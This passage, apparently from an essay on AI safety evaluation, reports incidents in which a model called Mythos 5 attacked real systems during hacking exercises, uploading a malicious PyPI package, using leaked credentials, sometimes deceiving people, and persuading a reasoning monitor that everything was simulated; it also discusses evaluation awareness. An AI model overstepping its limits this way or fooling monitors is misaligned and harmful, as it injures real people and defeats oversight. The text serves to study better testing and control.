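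Tests of Mythos 5's behaviour gave the wrong result. In the system card published with the model, Anthropic (2026) rated its alignment risk "very low" after a correction on June 25, a month before the incident. Anthropic's behavioural tests found the model roughly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A low overall rating can be compatible with bad behaviour in rare conditions, but those conditions occurred a month later.

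Anthropic had a similar failure. In September it analysed four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules.

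The missing test would not have needed many runs, but thinking of the right conditions for it was hard. If Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of every 43 runs, 13 independent runs under the same conditions would have had a 95% chance of showing the misbehaviour at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol had a single bad run, which suggests that it would have needed more than 100 runs for the same chance.

### What the model said and what it did

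In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had carried on. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether the attack would be harmful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that the people were simulated.

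The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the model misjudged whether a target was real, it always took a real target for a simulated one. Anthropic's findings in the PyPI case were slightly different. Hints that the internet was real had little effect, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

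None of this looks like an interest in reward. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and no attempt to evade oversight. Whatever went on inside the model, it seems to have acted like a person who wants to finish a job so badly that she convinces herself the rules don't apply. The danger came from the model continuing its task despite evidence of harm, so checking whether it had ambitions of its own would have been the wrong test.

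### Judging goals or judging conduct

There is still a case for treating goal-directedness as a warning sign. AISI puts the agent's persistence first among the causes of the incident. When one route failed, the agent looked for another, and some of the routes it found involved deceiving people, though nobody had told it to. Anyone writing a list of forbidden actions would have had to foresee each route. Someone who thinks of the agent as trying hard to get the flag can at least predict that it will keep looking, and can test what it does when a task has no permitted solution, a test Anthropic lacked.

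A regulator could also consider a system's goal-directedness before anyone has built it. Tests of conduct come later, and they may become less useful as models get better at recognising them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated than the previous version. He infers that similar scores on the alignment tests therefore mean developers are losing ground. This problem with testing led Cohen, Kolt and their co-authors to prefer a ban.

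A low score for goal-directedness may only mean that the testers chose the wrong goal. A high score is also weak evidence of danger, because customers pay for agents that keep going when the first method fails. An inspector who flagged every persistent agent would therefore flag the best products on the market.

Access is much easier to check, and restricting it doesn't require a theory of agency. AISI knew that the internet was open and the filters were off, and without that connection none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone outside. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But AISI had a reason for opening the internet, and cutting off access removes much of what makes an agent useful.

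A system's capability indicates how much harm it could do. OpenAI classifies its models by capability, and Zvi quotes the company's judgement that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for hacking and its High threshold for improving AI. Capability levels cover misuse as well as misalignment, which is an advantage over any criterion based only on goals. But they cannot distinguish a model that stays within its instructions from an equally capable one that does not.

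A system's conduct can show whether it is dangerous. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the GitHub attack from one point in its record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In a separate simulation based on the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These are large differences between models that the AI Agent Index would put in the same class.

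Judging conduct also avoids some of the arguments about what a model wants. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. AISI calls it cheating when a model gets a good result by breaking the rules of a test, but does not necessarily mean that the model intended to deceive.

Staged tests also have weaknesses. According to an AISI report of July 2025, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. A test built to provoke blackmail shows that blackmail is possible, but not how often it would happen in an office. Later work has tried to be more systematic. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varies twelve features of a model's environment, six strategic and six not, to estimate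 how much each contributes to unsanctioned behaviour. With enough such estimates, an inspector could identify the conditions under which a model is likely to break the rules, and avoid using it in those conditions.

A further weakness is that models can mislead human or automated monitors without planning to. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour, and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

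The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before deployment and more on gradual release and continuous monitoring. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family as Mythos 5, showed its most worrying behaviour only once Anthropic's own staff were using it under observation. Monitoring helps only if somebody examines the results in time. Mythos 5's upload to PyPI happened during one of Anthropic's regular pre-release evaluations, but the company found it in a scan of about 141,000 old records. Anthropic described the upload on July 30, two days after AISI had stopped its own tests.
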